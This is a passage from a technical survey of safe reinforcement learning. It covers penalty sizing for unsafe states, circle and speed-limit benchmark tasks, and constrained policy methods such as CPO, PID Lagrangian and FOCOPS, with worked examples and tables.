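In the textbook problem, an agent that never explores would avoid the cliff even if the reward for a fall were only −1, the same as for any other move, because a fall returns it to the start. The −100 matters only because random moves cause falls. At ε = 0.1, the row farthest from the cliff is better than the edge, despite its four extra moves, if each fall loses the agent more than about 4/0.22 ≈ 18 points, including those lost by repeating steps.

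A penalty must be larger when the agent can gain reward by entering the unsafe set. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study systems without randomness in which failure ends the task and the agent must never fail. They prove that a finite penalty is enough if there is a limit on how long the agent can take to fail once failure is unavoidable. Above a threshold, the best policy for the penalised reward is also the best safe policy, and raising the penalty further does not change it.

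The threshold depends on the rewards available on the way to failure and on the value of the worst state from which the agent can still stay safe. It also contains the factor 1/γ^T, where γ is the discount factor and T is the longest possible delay before an unavoidable failure. On a cliff the agent falls at once, so T = 0 and the factor is 1. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 steps, the factor is about 194 because the agent heavily discounts a distant penalty. With γ = 0.99 and the same delay, it is about 1.7.

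This result applies to a budget of zero. For a nonzero budget, Massiani and colleagues conclude that even the correct fixed penalty can leave safe and unsafe policies with equal scores, as in the earlier example with policies A, B and C.

### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works without knowledge of the particular task's rewards. They assume that unsafe states end the episode, and they define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their "Minmax penalty" is the reward

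min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C},

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, from any state and under any policy that eventually finishes. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. For each pair of different policies, it takes the largest difference in that chance across all states, and C is the smallest of these differences. It is 1 when actions fully determine the outcome and approaches 0 as chance takes over.

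The paper illustrates the formula with a chain of four states. From the start, one action leads to a halfway state and the other to an unsafe state, but with probability p the agent gets the opposite result. From the halfway state, it reaches the goal with probability 1 − p on each step and otherwise stays there. The designer chooses the reward for entering the unsafe state, and every other step earns −1.

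With p = 0, the safe route takes two steps and earns −2. If the unsafe state earns −1, the agent goes straight there, because that ends the episode sooner. The reward for the unsafe state has to be below −2 to prevent this.

With p = 0.25 and a reward of u for the unsafe state, the safer action has an expected return of −1.75 + 0.25u and the other action has −0.58 + 0.75u, so the safer action is better when u is below −2.33. The same calculation for other values of p gives the last column of this table.

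| Slip probability p | Controllability C | Minmax penalty | Reward needed in this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | below −2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −4 | below −2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −10 | below −2.67 |

The diameter is 2 in every row, so a formula that used only the diameter would always give −2, which is too mild whenever p is above zero. Dividing by C corrects this but makes the penalty harsher than necessary, partly because it has to work for any rewards within the same limits. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that every penalty harsher than theirs gives a safe optimal policy. They also claim that every milder one gives an unsafe policy, but the chain contradicts this. At p = 0.25, a reward of −3 is milder than −4, yet the safer action is already the better one. The Minmax penalty is therefore best read as sufficient for safety, though a smaller penalty may also work.

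In practice an agent cannot easily measure D or C, so the algorithm estimates the penalty from the state values it is already learning. The penalty for entering an unsafe state is the lowest value estimated so far minus the highest, or the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower. This estimate leaves out C, but the paper predicts that the penalty will still grow in a noisy environment, because accidents lower the value estimates.

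They tested the rule on a gridworld with lava, where the agent earns +1 at the goal and −0.1 per step, and a random action replaces its choice a quarter of the time. They also tried fixed lava rewards between 0 and −5. Mild penalties produced policies that ended episodes early in the lava, and harsh penalties slowed learning. The learned penalty gave a good balance between avoiding the lava and learning quickly. When they made random actions more likely, the algorithm learned a larger penalty, but the failure rate still rose because the agent starts next to the lava and no penalty can prevent every random step into it.

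Learning is probably slow because one accident can outweigh many ordinary steps. The experiment used a learning rate of 0.1, so each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. If an action's estimate is near zero and the agent slips into lava with a reward of −5, the estimate drops by about 0.5, which equals the total penalty for five steps. The agent then needs to try the action more times to find out whether it is bad or the slip was bad luck, but it will tend to avoid the action.

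Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tried a harder version of a Safety Gym navigation task, in which touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which has no cost budget, learned risky routes that collected reward quickly but often ended in a collision. Its Lagrangian version and CPO, both with a cost budget of zero, did similarly. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often, but its returns were lower. We can't tell how much of that reduction was necessary, because the experiment does not give the best return a safe policy could achieve.

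### Penalising a strip beside the boundary

A designer can also penalise the agent before it reaches the unsafe set. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, compared this approach with their own method, a safety filter. In two tasks a ball had to follow a moving target inside a box, and in two others a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. Crossing the boundary ended the episode. They penalised the agent in a strip along the boundary, scaling the penalty to each task's reward: 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship. They tried six strip widths from 0.08 to 0.23, with ten training runs for each.

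At every width, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. The best width differed between tasks, and the results showed no clear trend as the strip grew wider. The penalty improved returns in the ball tasks but made them strongly negative in the spaceship tasks.

The set-up suggests some reasons. The ball's box runs from 0 to 1 in each direction and targets appear between 0.2 and 0.8, so the widest strip covers some possible target positions. For the spaceship, the penalty for a single step in the strip is as large as the reward for reaching the target. A crash also stops any further penalties, which gives the agent the same kind of incentive as the chain's mild penalty does.

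The experiment is weaker evidence about penalty size, because Dalal and colleagues varied the width of the strip but kept the penalty fixed within each task. They also counted violations in evaluation episodes throughout training, including early episodes, when the agent had learned little. A larger penalty could not have prevented the first violations, because the agent can learn from a penalty only after incurring it.

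### Penalty size in recent work

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not produced a single penalty that suits every task. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the estimate from *ROSARL*, setting the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values. The main advantage of this method is that it gives the designer no new parameter to tune. For agents that learn from recorded data, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses the range of rewards and the number of steps before the agent reaches an unsafe state to derive how low the estimated value of an unsafe action must be.

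*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares, across several tasks, different weights for a penalty on proposed actions that a safety filter has to correct. On a quadrotor, only the higher weights reduced the filter's interventions while keeping learning stable, whereas on a pendulum every weight worked. In a navigation task with an obstacle always between the start and the goal, a low weight gave the best convergence. This is the task where reward and safety conflict, and the best safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set. A large penalty may be least suitable there because the agent has to learn to choose actions close to those it is penalised for.

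A policy that stays random creates a further difficulty. Some widely used algorithms give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, with a weight called the temperature. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied this bonus in a cliff-walking task with a smaller cliff of three squares. When they blocked all moves onto the cliff, agents with a higher temperature took longer routes farther from the edge, because a square beside the cliff allows fewer moves and so less opportunity to earn the bonus.

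If a penalty replaces the block, the best policy still gives every action some probability, including the step off the cliff, so no finite penalty can reproduce the constraint exactly. A large enough penalty can make a fatal step as unlikely as the designer wants. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe, so an agent that always takes that action after training never falls. However, the penalty has to grow with the temperature, and Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large one can make learning numerically unstable when the agent approximates its values, for example with a neural network, instead of storing them in a table.

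## Circle tasks: the highest reward lies outside the permitted area

In a circle task, the agent earns the most reward outside the permitted area, because part or all of the target circle lies there. In the cliff task, by contrast, a fall never helps the agent, so a well-trained agent has no reason to cross the edge.

### The original task and its descendants

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used the task to test CPO, the trust-region method they introduced in the same paper. They trained three simulated robots on it: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. At each step the robot receives

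reward = (x·v_y − y·v_x) / (1 + |r − ρ|)

cost = 1 if |x| > x_lim, and 0 otherwise,

where (x, y) is its position, (v_x, v_y) its velocity, r its distance from the centre and ρ the radius of the target circle. The top of the fraction equals r times the tangential speed, which is the part of the velocity that carries the robot around the centre. Running straight towards the centre or away from it earns nothing. The bottom of the fraction is 1 on the target circle and grows with the distance from it. The boundary is not a physical wall, so the cost signal is the only thing that discourages the robot from crossing.

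For the ant, ρ is 10 and x_lim is 3, so the permitted area is a strip 6 units wide through the middle of a circle 20 units across. At the same speed, a loop of radius 3 inside the strip earns 3/8 per unit of speed, compared with 10 on the target circle, or about 4% of the peak. The ant does much better on a long, thin circuit that follows the target circle at the two ends of the strip and runs along the strip's edges in between. By numerical integration, this circuit earns about 30% of the peak, again at constant speed.

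A shorter loop may earn more than that circuit. The ant would stay at one end of the strip, run across it along the target circle, and return along a straight line 7 units from the centre. It would lose reward on the way back by moving in the wrong direction, but the loss is small that far from the target circle. This loop earns about 34% of the peak, but it needs more sharp turns, and a real gait might slow down too much for the loop to earn more. With either route, the constraint removes roughly two-thirds of the reward, before allowing for the small cost budget of 10.

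Later versions changed the task in ways that affect how much reward an agent loses by staying inside the permitted area. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) rebuilt it in different software for the ant and the humanoid, with the same radius and limits. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) kept the ant and added a ball, a car and a flying drone. The documentation for Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* describes a version with two walls at one level and four at the next. Its formula divides the numerator by r, so the reward is the tangential speed divided by one plus the distance from the target radius. A small loop therefore loses reward only for being far from the target radius, and no longer also for being small. CRAX uses the same formula on a much smaller circle and adds hazards inside the boundary at its two harder levels.

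### How CPO updates a policy

A Lagrangian method learns its multiplier gradually and can exceed the budget until the multiplier is large enough. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to meet the budget, at least approximately, so CPO recomputes the multiplier from scratch at each update.

The method first runs the current policy for a batch of episodes. From these it estimates g, the gradient of return, b, the gradient of cost, and c, the amount by which the current cost exceeds the budget (negative if the policy is within it). It then looks for the change Δ in the policy's parameters that will

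maximise g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the budget. The second defines the trust region. The matrix H measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's action probabilities, and δ limits how far those probabilities may move in one update. Both gradients are reliable only near the current policy, so a large step could have effects they don't predict.

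As an example, suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, so a step has length at most 1. Return rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter and 4 per unit of the second. Cost rises by 5 per unit of the second parameter and doesn't depend on the first. The cost budget is 25.

- If the current cost is 22, the step with the highest predicted return is (0.6, 0.8), which would gain 5 but raise the cost to 26. CPO takes (0.8, 0.6) instead. It gains 4.8 and reaches a cost of exactly 25.
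- If the current cost is 28, the second parameter has to fall by at least 0.6. The best step is (0.8, −0.6), which brings the cost back to 25 and leaves the return unchanged.
- If the current cost is 32, no permitted step is enough, because the largest possible reduction is 5. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step (0, −1), which reduces the cost as fast as possible. The predicted cost is 27 and the return falls by 4.

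The last case is the recovery step. In general it is

Δ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b,

the step to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers cost fastest. After either kind of step, CPO checks the proposed policy against its sample estimates and shortens the step if they show a violation.

Achiam and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly an update can go wrong. If the current policy meets the budget, the next policy's cost exceeds it by at most

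√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost under the old policy. In their experiments γ was 0.995 and δ was 0.01, which makes the limit about 5,600 times ε. Even with ε as small as 0.01, the guarantee would permit an overshoot of 56, when the budgets in the circle tasks were 5 and 10. The bound explains why small steps are safer, but the evidence that CPO respects a budget in practice has to come from experiments.

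To allow for errors in the estimates, the experiments also used a stricter cost signal. A second neural network predicted the probability that the robot would enter the unsafe set within the next few steps (5 for the point mass, 20 for the other robots), and CPO added this probability to the cost. The robot therefore incurs a cost for approaching the boundary as well as for crossing it, which has much the same effect as a safety margin.

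### The 2017 results and a later comparison

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with TRPO, which ignores cost, and with primal-dual optimization (PDO), a Lagrangian method that they gave the same trust-region steps as CPO. TRPO broke the constraint on every task, so the constraint was binding. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, nearly exactly for the point mass. PDO usually ended within the limit but often overshot or overcorrected during training.

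The ant task shows why a slowly changing multiplier can fail. For roughly the first 350 iterations, the robot could barely run, so it rarely left the strip and PDO kept the multiplier low. Then the robot learned to run, its cost jumped, and the multiplier was too low to keep it in the strip. For the point mass, starting with a very high multiplier avoided violations but could substantially reduce the return.

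Fixed penalties did worse. With a weight of 1 on cost, the ant maximised its reward and accumulated very large costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. The earlier example with policies A, B and C has the same kind of jump between ignoring cost and avoiding it. Learning probably makes the jump worse here, because an ant penalised heavily for leaving the permitted area early in training may never learn to run the circuit.

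These comparisons measured the stricter cost signal because the methods were constraining that signal. In a separate test on the original cost, almost all of CPO's error came from using the stricter signal, and CPO without it came close to the limit.

The results showed that CPO could hold a cost near its limit on these tasks. They were weaker evidence that it earned as much reward as the limit allowed, and Gronauer's later comparison suggests that it often did not. He tuned each method separately on each task, averaged the results over four training runs, and tested the final policies without exploration noise. The cost limit was 25. The returns below are fractions of TRPO's return.

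| Robot | TRPO's cost, as a multiple of the limit | Best return within the limit | CPO's return | Share of the limit CPO used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 3.19 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Car | 5.49 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Drone | 5.10 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Ant | 11.8 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

CPO used almost the whole cost budget with every robot, as the best safe policy must when the constraint is binding, but it earned far less reward than the best method. For the car and the ant, the Lagrangian version of TRPO earned more than twice as much at a similar cost. CPO's learning shortfall was therefore at least 0.24 of TRPO's return for the ball and between 0.37 and 0.42 for the other robots.

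If TRPO's return were the highest possible, the constraint itself would reduce the return by at most 4% for the ball and 26% for the ant. Part of that difference may come from the cost limit. The ball's episodes last 250 steps and the ant's last 1,000, so at a cost of 1 per step outside, the same limit would let the ball spend 10% of its time there and the ant only 2.5%. The best safe policy found for the drone, by PDO, used only 56% of the limit, so a better safe policy almost certainly exists, and the constraint probably reduces the drone's return by less than 20%.

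This comparison differs from the 2017 experiment because Gronauer left out the stricter cost signal and used different robots, episode lengths and limits. He also reduced the exploration noise steadily to zero during training, and found this crucial for meeting the constraint by the end. CPO met the limit under this schedule, although Ray and colleagues had seen it overshoot with constant noise.

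### The price of the constraint in CRAX

The CRAX task has a simpler geometry than the original, so the reward lost by staying inside the permitted area is easier to estimate. The estimate still requires the target radius, and the costs that Tomilin and colleagues report for PPO imply a value close to 1.5.

At the two harder levels, the permitted area is a square, and PPO's cost was 98.8 and 99.4 over 1,000 steps. This is consistent with an orbit entirely outside the square, where each step adds 0.1 to the cost. At the easiest level, only the x-coordinate has a limit, ±1.125, and PPO's cost was 45.0, which corresponds to about 450 steps outside the limit, or 45% of the episode. That is close to the 46% of a circle of radius 1.5 that lies beyond ±1.125.

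At the inferred cost of 0.1 per step, a budget of 25 allows the robot to spend 250 steps, a quarter of the episode, outside the boundary if it touches no hazards.

At the hardest level the square's edges are at ±0.975. The largest concentric circle that fits inside has a radius of 0.975, which is 0.525 from the target. At equal speed it earns

1 / (1 + 0.525) ≈ 0.66

of the peak reward. PPO earned 127.5 at this level, so the loop would earn about 84. An agent that followed PPO's orbit in a quarter of its episodes and the inner loop in the rest would use the whole budget and earn about 95 on average.

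On the easiest level, the robot can take a better path without leaving the permitted area. It follows the target circle where |x| is below 1.125 and moves straight along the boundary where the circle lies outside. This path earns about 88% of the peak. The next table gives the same estimates for each level, using PPO's return as the peak, beside the best result from a method that kept its average cost below 25.

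| Level | Limits | PPO's return | Estimated return at zero cost | Estimated return at a cost of 25 | Best learned safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x: ±1.125 | 127.0 | 112 | 120 | 114.5 |
| 2 | x and y: ±1.05 | 127.2 | 88 | 98 | 88.4 |
| 3 | x and y: ±0.975 | 127.5 | 84 | 95 | 57.7 |

By these estimates, the constraint lowers the highest achievable reward by about 7 points at the easiest level and about 33 at the hardest. The best learned policy falls another 6 points short at the easiest level and 37 at the hardest. Most of the increase in loss from the easiest level to the hardest would then come from imperfect learning rather than from the constraint.

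That conclusion relies on estimates that leave out the hazards (one at the second level and two at the third). The robot has to avoid them or spend part of its budget on them, so it probably gives up more reward at those levels than estimated. The estimates also assume perfect control, with no safety margin.

Equal speed is another strong assumption, because a tighter turn needs more sideways force. If the available sideways force limits the robot's speed, its top speed on a circle grows with the square root of the radius. The inner loop would then be about 19% slower than the target circle and earn 53% of the peak instead of 66%. The estimated best safe return at the hardest level would fall from 95 to about 82, and the best learned policy's shortfall would fall from 37 to 25.

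The shape of the path matters less than in the original task. A path that follows the edges of the small square exactly earns about 64% of the peak, slightly less than the circle, because near the corners much of the robot's motion is towards or away from the centre. A circle that bulges a little towards the corners earns about 67%. The target circle is also small compared with the 1 in the reward formula, so a robot that kept its speed would earn at least 40% of the peak anywhere inside the circle, whereas the same kind of loop earned almost nothing in the original task.

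The differences between methods are clearer on the easiest level, which has no hazards. CRPO, which improves reward while the cost is within the budget and reduces cost when it is not, earned 114.5 at a cost of 24.7. PPOPID, a Lagrangian method that adjusts its multiplier with a feedback controller, earned 90.5 at a cost of 21.8. PPOPID therefore fell at least 24 points short of the best return possible within the budget, more than three times the estimated reward lost to the constraint itself. A fixed penalty did better than PPOPID on both measures, with a return of 103.8 and a cost of 11.9. Two other methods, P3O and FOCOPS, ended over the budget.

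Tomilin and colleagues plotted two paths from the hardest level, and both fit this geometry. Even the corners of the square are only 1.38 from the centre, so PPO's wide orbit never enters the permitted area. CRPO's tighter loop briefly grazes one hazard. Over many episodes, CRPO averaged a return of 67.4 at a cost of 25.3, which is 0.3 over the limit, so the table leaves it out. The highest return below the limit was FOCOPS's 57.7. Accepting CRPO's small overshoot would reduce the shortfall by about 10 points.

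During training at the easiest level, every safe-learning method that Tomilin and colleagues tracked went noticeably over the budget on this task at some stage. They attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

### Equal costs from different behaviour

A total cost does not show how a robot's time outside the permitted area was distributed. On the easiest CRAX level, one robot might cut across the boundary for a few steps on every lap, while another might spend 250 consecutive steps outside and the rest of the episode inside. Both would have a cost of 25, so a CMDP would treat them as equally safe.

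Suppose two agents each spend 25 steps of an episode outside the permitted area, one in 25 separate crossings of one step and the other in a single crossing of 25 steps. The longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes, distinguishes them, because it is 1 for the first agent and 25 for the second. The second agent is more dangerous where harm builds up with continuous exposure, as when a motor overheats. The first may be more dangerous where each crossing carries its own risk, as when stepping into traffic.

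The longest unsafe run can't replace the total number of unsafe steps. An agent that is unsafe on every other step of a 1,000-step episode has 500 unsafe steps, but its longest unsafe run is only one step. With both numbers, a reader can tell brief, frequent violations from long, rare ones.

The difference between one long unsafe run and many short ones is easiest to see when the reward has a single peak inside the unsafe set. Suppose an agent moves on a plane, its reward falls by 1 for each unit of distance from the peak, and a disc of radius 1 containing the peak is unsafe. An agent that ignores the safety constraint will go to the peak and stay there, so its unsafe steps form one very long run. An agent that returns to the peak for one step at a time may take the same total number of unsafe steps in short visits.

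Moving the peak changes only how much the reward conflicts with the constraint. If the peak is at the centre of the disc, an agent that must stay outside can get no closer than 1 unit, so the constraint lowers its reward by 1 unit per step. The loss falls to 0.2 if the peak is 0.8 from the centre, and to zero for an agent with perfect control if the peak is on the edge or outside. If a method still loses reward when the peak is outside the disc, the loss comes from noise or from learning. A fixed circle task doesn't allow this check, because its return combines the loss due to the constraint with any loss due to noise or learning.

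### Tempting policies and false sensor readings

Researchers call a policy "tempting" if it breaks the constraint and earns more reward than the best policy within the budget. Such policies exist whenever the constraint is binding. A circle task has many of them, including PPO's orbit and any loop slightly wider than the best safe loop.

Tempting policies make an agent vulnerable to observation errors. On the hardest CRAX level without its hazards, a robot can run a loop of radius 0.975, exactly at the boundary. If an attacker or a faulty sensor makes the robot's distance from the centre appear 0.1 too small, the robot will correct outwards and settle on a loop of radius 1.075. By the same geometry, 55% of that loop lies outside the square, so the cost rises from 0 to about 55, more than twice the budget. The return also rises, by about 7%, because the robot is nearer the target circle.

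An operator who watched only the return would see an improvement. On a task where unsafe states earn little reward, the same error would more often lower the return, which would give some warning. An attacker can also exploit the link between high reward and unsafe states by choosing the false readings that raise the agent's reward the most. On a circle task, those readings will tend to push the robot over the boundary even if the attacker knows nothing about the cost.

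A safety margin protects against errors of a known size. If the reading is never wrong by more than 0.1, the robot can aim for a radius of 0.875 and stay inside the square whatever the error. At equal speed, its return falls from 66% of the peak to 62%, about 5 points on the CRAX scale. Training with perturbed readings may teach an agent to keep such a margin. As with noise, this loss is due to the constraint if the error is unavoidable, and is part of the learning shortfall if the sensor is accurate in use.

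## Speed limits on running robots: more speed earns more reward

A speed limit creates a simpler conflict between reward and safety than a circle does. The faster a robot runs forwards, the more reward it earns, but every speed above a fixed limit is unsafe. The highest reward therefore lies inside the unsafe set. Before training a safe agent, a designer can use the limit to estimate much of the reward lost to the constraint.

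### The task and its limits

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* introduced speed-limit tasks for six simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The cost at each step was the robot's speed, and the budget was half the cost that a PPO agent incurred after a million training steps. A robot could therefore run fast for part of an episode if it ran slowly for the rest.

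Later versions limit the speed at every step. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot is above the limit and 0 otherwise. The limit is half the highest speed that PPO reached after a million training steps, which gives 1.4149 m/s for the humanoid and 2.6222 m/s for the ant. For both robots, the limit applies to speed in any direction, while the reward is for forward speed only.

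In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues limit the humanoid's speed to 1.41, 1.06 or 0.71 m/s, which they describe as 1, 0.75 and 0.5 times a baseline speed that an unconstrained agent reaches. The first limit matches Safety-Gymnasium's, so the baseline is apparently only half of PPO's top speed, which would make the three limits about 50%, 38% and 25% of that top speed. At the loosest limit, the PPO humanoid had a cost of 1,153 in episodes of up to 2,000 steps, so the constraint is clearly binding.

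### What the limit alone takes away

Suppose the reward at each step is simply the robot's speed. Let v_max be its top speed, v_lim the limit and N the number of steps, and let each speeding step cost 1. The best policy within a budget of d runs at the limit and sprints at top speed on d steps. If changes of speed take no time, its return is

N·v_lim + d·(v_max − v_lim),

and the price of the constraint is (N − d)·(v_max − v_lim).

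A budget of 25 speeding steps in a 1,000-step episode allows speeding on 2.5% of steps. If the limit is half the top speed, the best safe policy earns 51.25% of the highest return. The constraint accounts for the other 48.75%, and any further loss comes from imperfect learning. CRAX's velocity episodes last 2,000 steps, so the same budget allows speeding on only 1.25% of steps.

The actual reward depends on more than speed. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) gives it as a weighted sum of forward speed and a bonus for each step the robot stays upright, minus a penalty for the force it applies at its joints. A fall ends the episode. Because a slow robot earns the same bonus as a fast one, the speed limit removes a smaller share of the return than it would if speed were the only reward. The table shows the share a perfect safe policy would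 keep in CRAX if the humanoid's top speed were 2.83 m/s, twice the loosest limit.

| Humanoid limit | Share kept if reward = speed | Share kept if reward = 1 + speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 m/s | 51% | 64% |
| 1.06 m/s | 38% | 54% |
| 0.71 m/s | 26% | 45% |

An agent that trains for longer than a million steps may run faster than 2.83 m/s, which would lower every figure in the table.

The ant provides a rough test of the method. To check CRAX against Safety-Gymnasium, Tomilin and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of PPO on both, with a speed limit of 2.62 m/s, a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps per episode. Both agents reached a return close to 3,000. If the weights on speed and on staying upright are both 1, an ant that ran at the limit and sprinted at twice that speed on 25 steps would earn about 3,690 before the penalty for joint forces. The learning shortfall is then at most about 690,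 and probably less, because any running ant incurs some of that penalty. The limit itself would reduce the return by about 2,560, although faster running may also need more force. On these assumptions, most of the lost reward comes from the limit.

### Charging for speeding steps or for excess speed

With a cost of 0 or 1, a robot already over the limit can go faster at no extra cost. CRAX also offers a cost that grows with the excess speed, w·max(0, v − v_lim), where w is a weight. With w = 1, a budget of 25 allows 25 steps at 1 m/s over the limit, or 1,000 steps at 0.025 m/s over. If the reward is speed, each option adds 25 to the return, so the best safe return is N·v_lim + d for any robot fast enough to use the whole budget. The growing cost suits dangers that increase with speed, such as the force of a collision.

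The two costs also require different safety margins. Suppose a robot's speed fluctuates around its target with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. As in the earlier worked example, it has to aim 0.196 m/s below the limit to keep the 0-or-1 cost at 25 over 1,000 steps. With the growing cost, it needs a margin of about 0.034 m/s, because small excesses add little cost. The smaller margin doesn't make the growing cost a better measure of safety, since the two budgets have different units. In the original tasks, where the cost is the speed itself, slow steps offset fast ones and the robot needs no margin.

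A 0-or-1 cost also gives the agent less to learn from, because a robot running far above the limit gets the same cost after it slows down a little. *V-OCBF* (2025), which trains safety filters on recorded data, replaces the 0-or-1 signal with the limit minus the current speed. This value changes whenever the speed does, and it also shows how close a safe robot is to the limit.

### The Lagrangian method

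The Lagrangian method combines return and cost into a single score,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

If a policy's cost is 35 and the budget is 25, its score is its return minus 10λ, which falls without limit as λ grows. If a policy is within the budget, its lowest score is at λ = 0 and equals its return. The policy whose lowest score is highest is therefore the one with the highest return within the budget.

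The algorithm alternates between two updates. It changes the policy to raise J_r − λ·J_c, leaving out λ·d because the policy does not affect it. It also changes λ to lower the score. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so a small step downhill is

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I·(J_c − d)),

where K_I is a learning rate. The multiplier rises when the cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. With a binding constraint, it can settle only when the cost equals the budget, and its value is then the slope of the ideal tradeoff curve.

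### Why the cost oscillates

Suppose reward alone raises the cost by 10 at each iteration and each unit of λ lowers it by 10, so λ = 1 would hold the cost steady. The run starts with a cost of 25 and λ = 0, and K_I is 0.1. At each iteration the algorithm measures the cost, updates λ and then updates the policy. The last two columns of the table show the same run with an extra term in the rule for λ.

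| Iteration | Cost | λ | Cost with extra term | λ with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 35 | 1 | 35 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 35 | 2 | 30 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 25 | 2 | 22.5 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 21.3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 24.4 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 25 | 0 | 26.6 | 1.05 |

At iteration 3 of the ordinary run, the cost is back at 25, but λ is 2 because it has accumulated the two earlier overshoots. The cost therefore falls to 15 before λ comes down, and the cycle repeats every six iterations. The average cost is exactly 25, but if training stops at iteration 2, the final policy is 10 over the budget. If it stops at iteration 5, the policy is 10 under the budget and probably gives up some return.

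Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the ordinary rule is what engineers call integral control: it responds to the accumulated error. In their experiments λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They replace it with a PID rule, which has proportional, integral and derivative terms:

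Δ = J_c − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_c − previous J_c)).

The proportional term responds to the current overshoot and disappears as soon as the cost returns to the budget. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is rising, even within the budget, and has no effect when the cost falls. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian rule. The extra term in the table is proportional, with K_P = 0.05, and the oscillations shrink when it is added.

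Stooke and colleagues also explain the effect mathematically. Write θ for the policy's parameters and g for J_c − d. With very small updates, θ follows the equation of a weight on a spring:

θ̈ + (A + K_P·∇g∇gᵀ)·θ̇ + K_I·g·∇g = 0.

The last term acts like a spring, pulling the cost back towards the budget, and the middle term acts like friction. The matrix A depends on the curvature of return and cost. In the example, both are linear, so A is zero and the ordinary method oscillates forever. The proportional term can add friction but never removes any.

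They tested the rule in Safety Gym. On a button-pressing task with the four-legged Doggo, the cost oscillated under the ordinary rule at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four. A faster integral rule also reduced them but eventually lowered the return, because λ swung between extremes and interrupted the agent's learning. With the proportional term, the return stayed high over a wide range of K_I. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

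A PID controller's settings still have to suit the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same but λ must be ten times as large, so the old settings respond too weakly. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient at each update. With this correction, learning was nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

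Later comparisons disagree about how much PID control helps. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, from a software library of safe-learning algorithms, compares methods on four tasks over 10 million steps. The ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO fluctuated widely, and PID control markedly reduced the largest violations. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between a PID method and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car had to reach goals among hazards, the PID method had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). Both methods control the average cost, so neither directly limits how much single episodes vary around it.

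### The two steps of FOCOPS

FOCOPS limits the size of each policy update, as CPO does, but avoids CPO's calculations with the large matrix H. *CSPO* (2026) describes its first step as a search for the policy with the highest predicted return, among those that keep predicted cost within d and action probabilities close to the current policy's. This search covers all policies, including those the neural network can't represent.

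The answer has a simple form. Let A_r(s, a) be the advantage of action a in state s, meaning how much more return it leads to than the current policy's average there, and let A_c(s, a) be the same quantity for cost. The new probability of the action is proportional to

π_k(a|s) · exp((A_r(s, a) − λ·A_c(s, a)) / β),

where π_k is the current policy and β, the temperature, sets how sharply the policy may change. Suppose a robot speeds up or slows down with equal probability, and that speeding up has an advantage of 1 in both return and cost while slowing down has −1 in both. With β = 1.5, the probability of speeding up rises to 0.79 if λ = 0, stays at 0.5 if λ = 1, and falls to 0.21 if λ = 2.

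In the second step, FOCOPS trains the network to match these ideal probabilities as closely as possible, using data the current policy has just collected. It ignores states where the policy has already changed too much. The theory requires new values of λ and β at each update, but in practice *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* fixes β and adjusts λ with the same integral rule as the Lagrangian method. FOCOPS can therefore have the same delay, although the small policy changes may reduce its effects.

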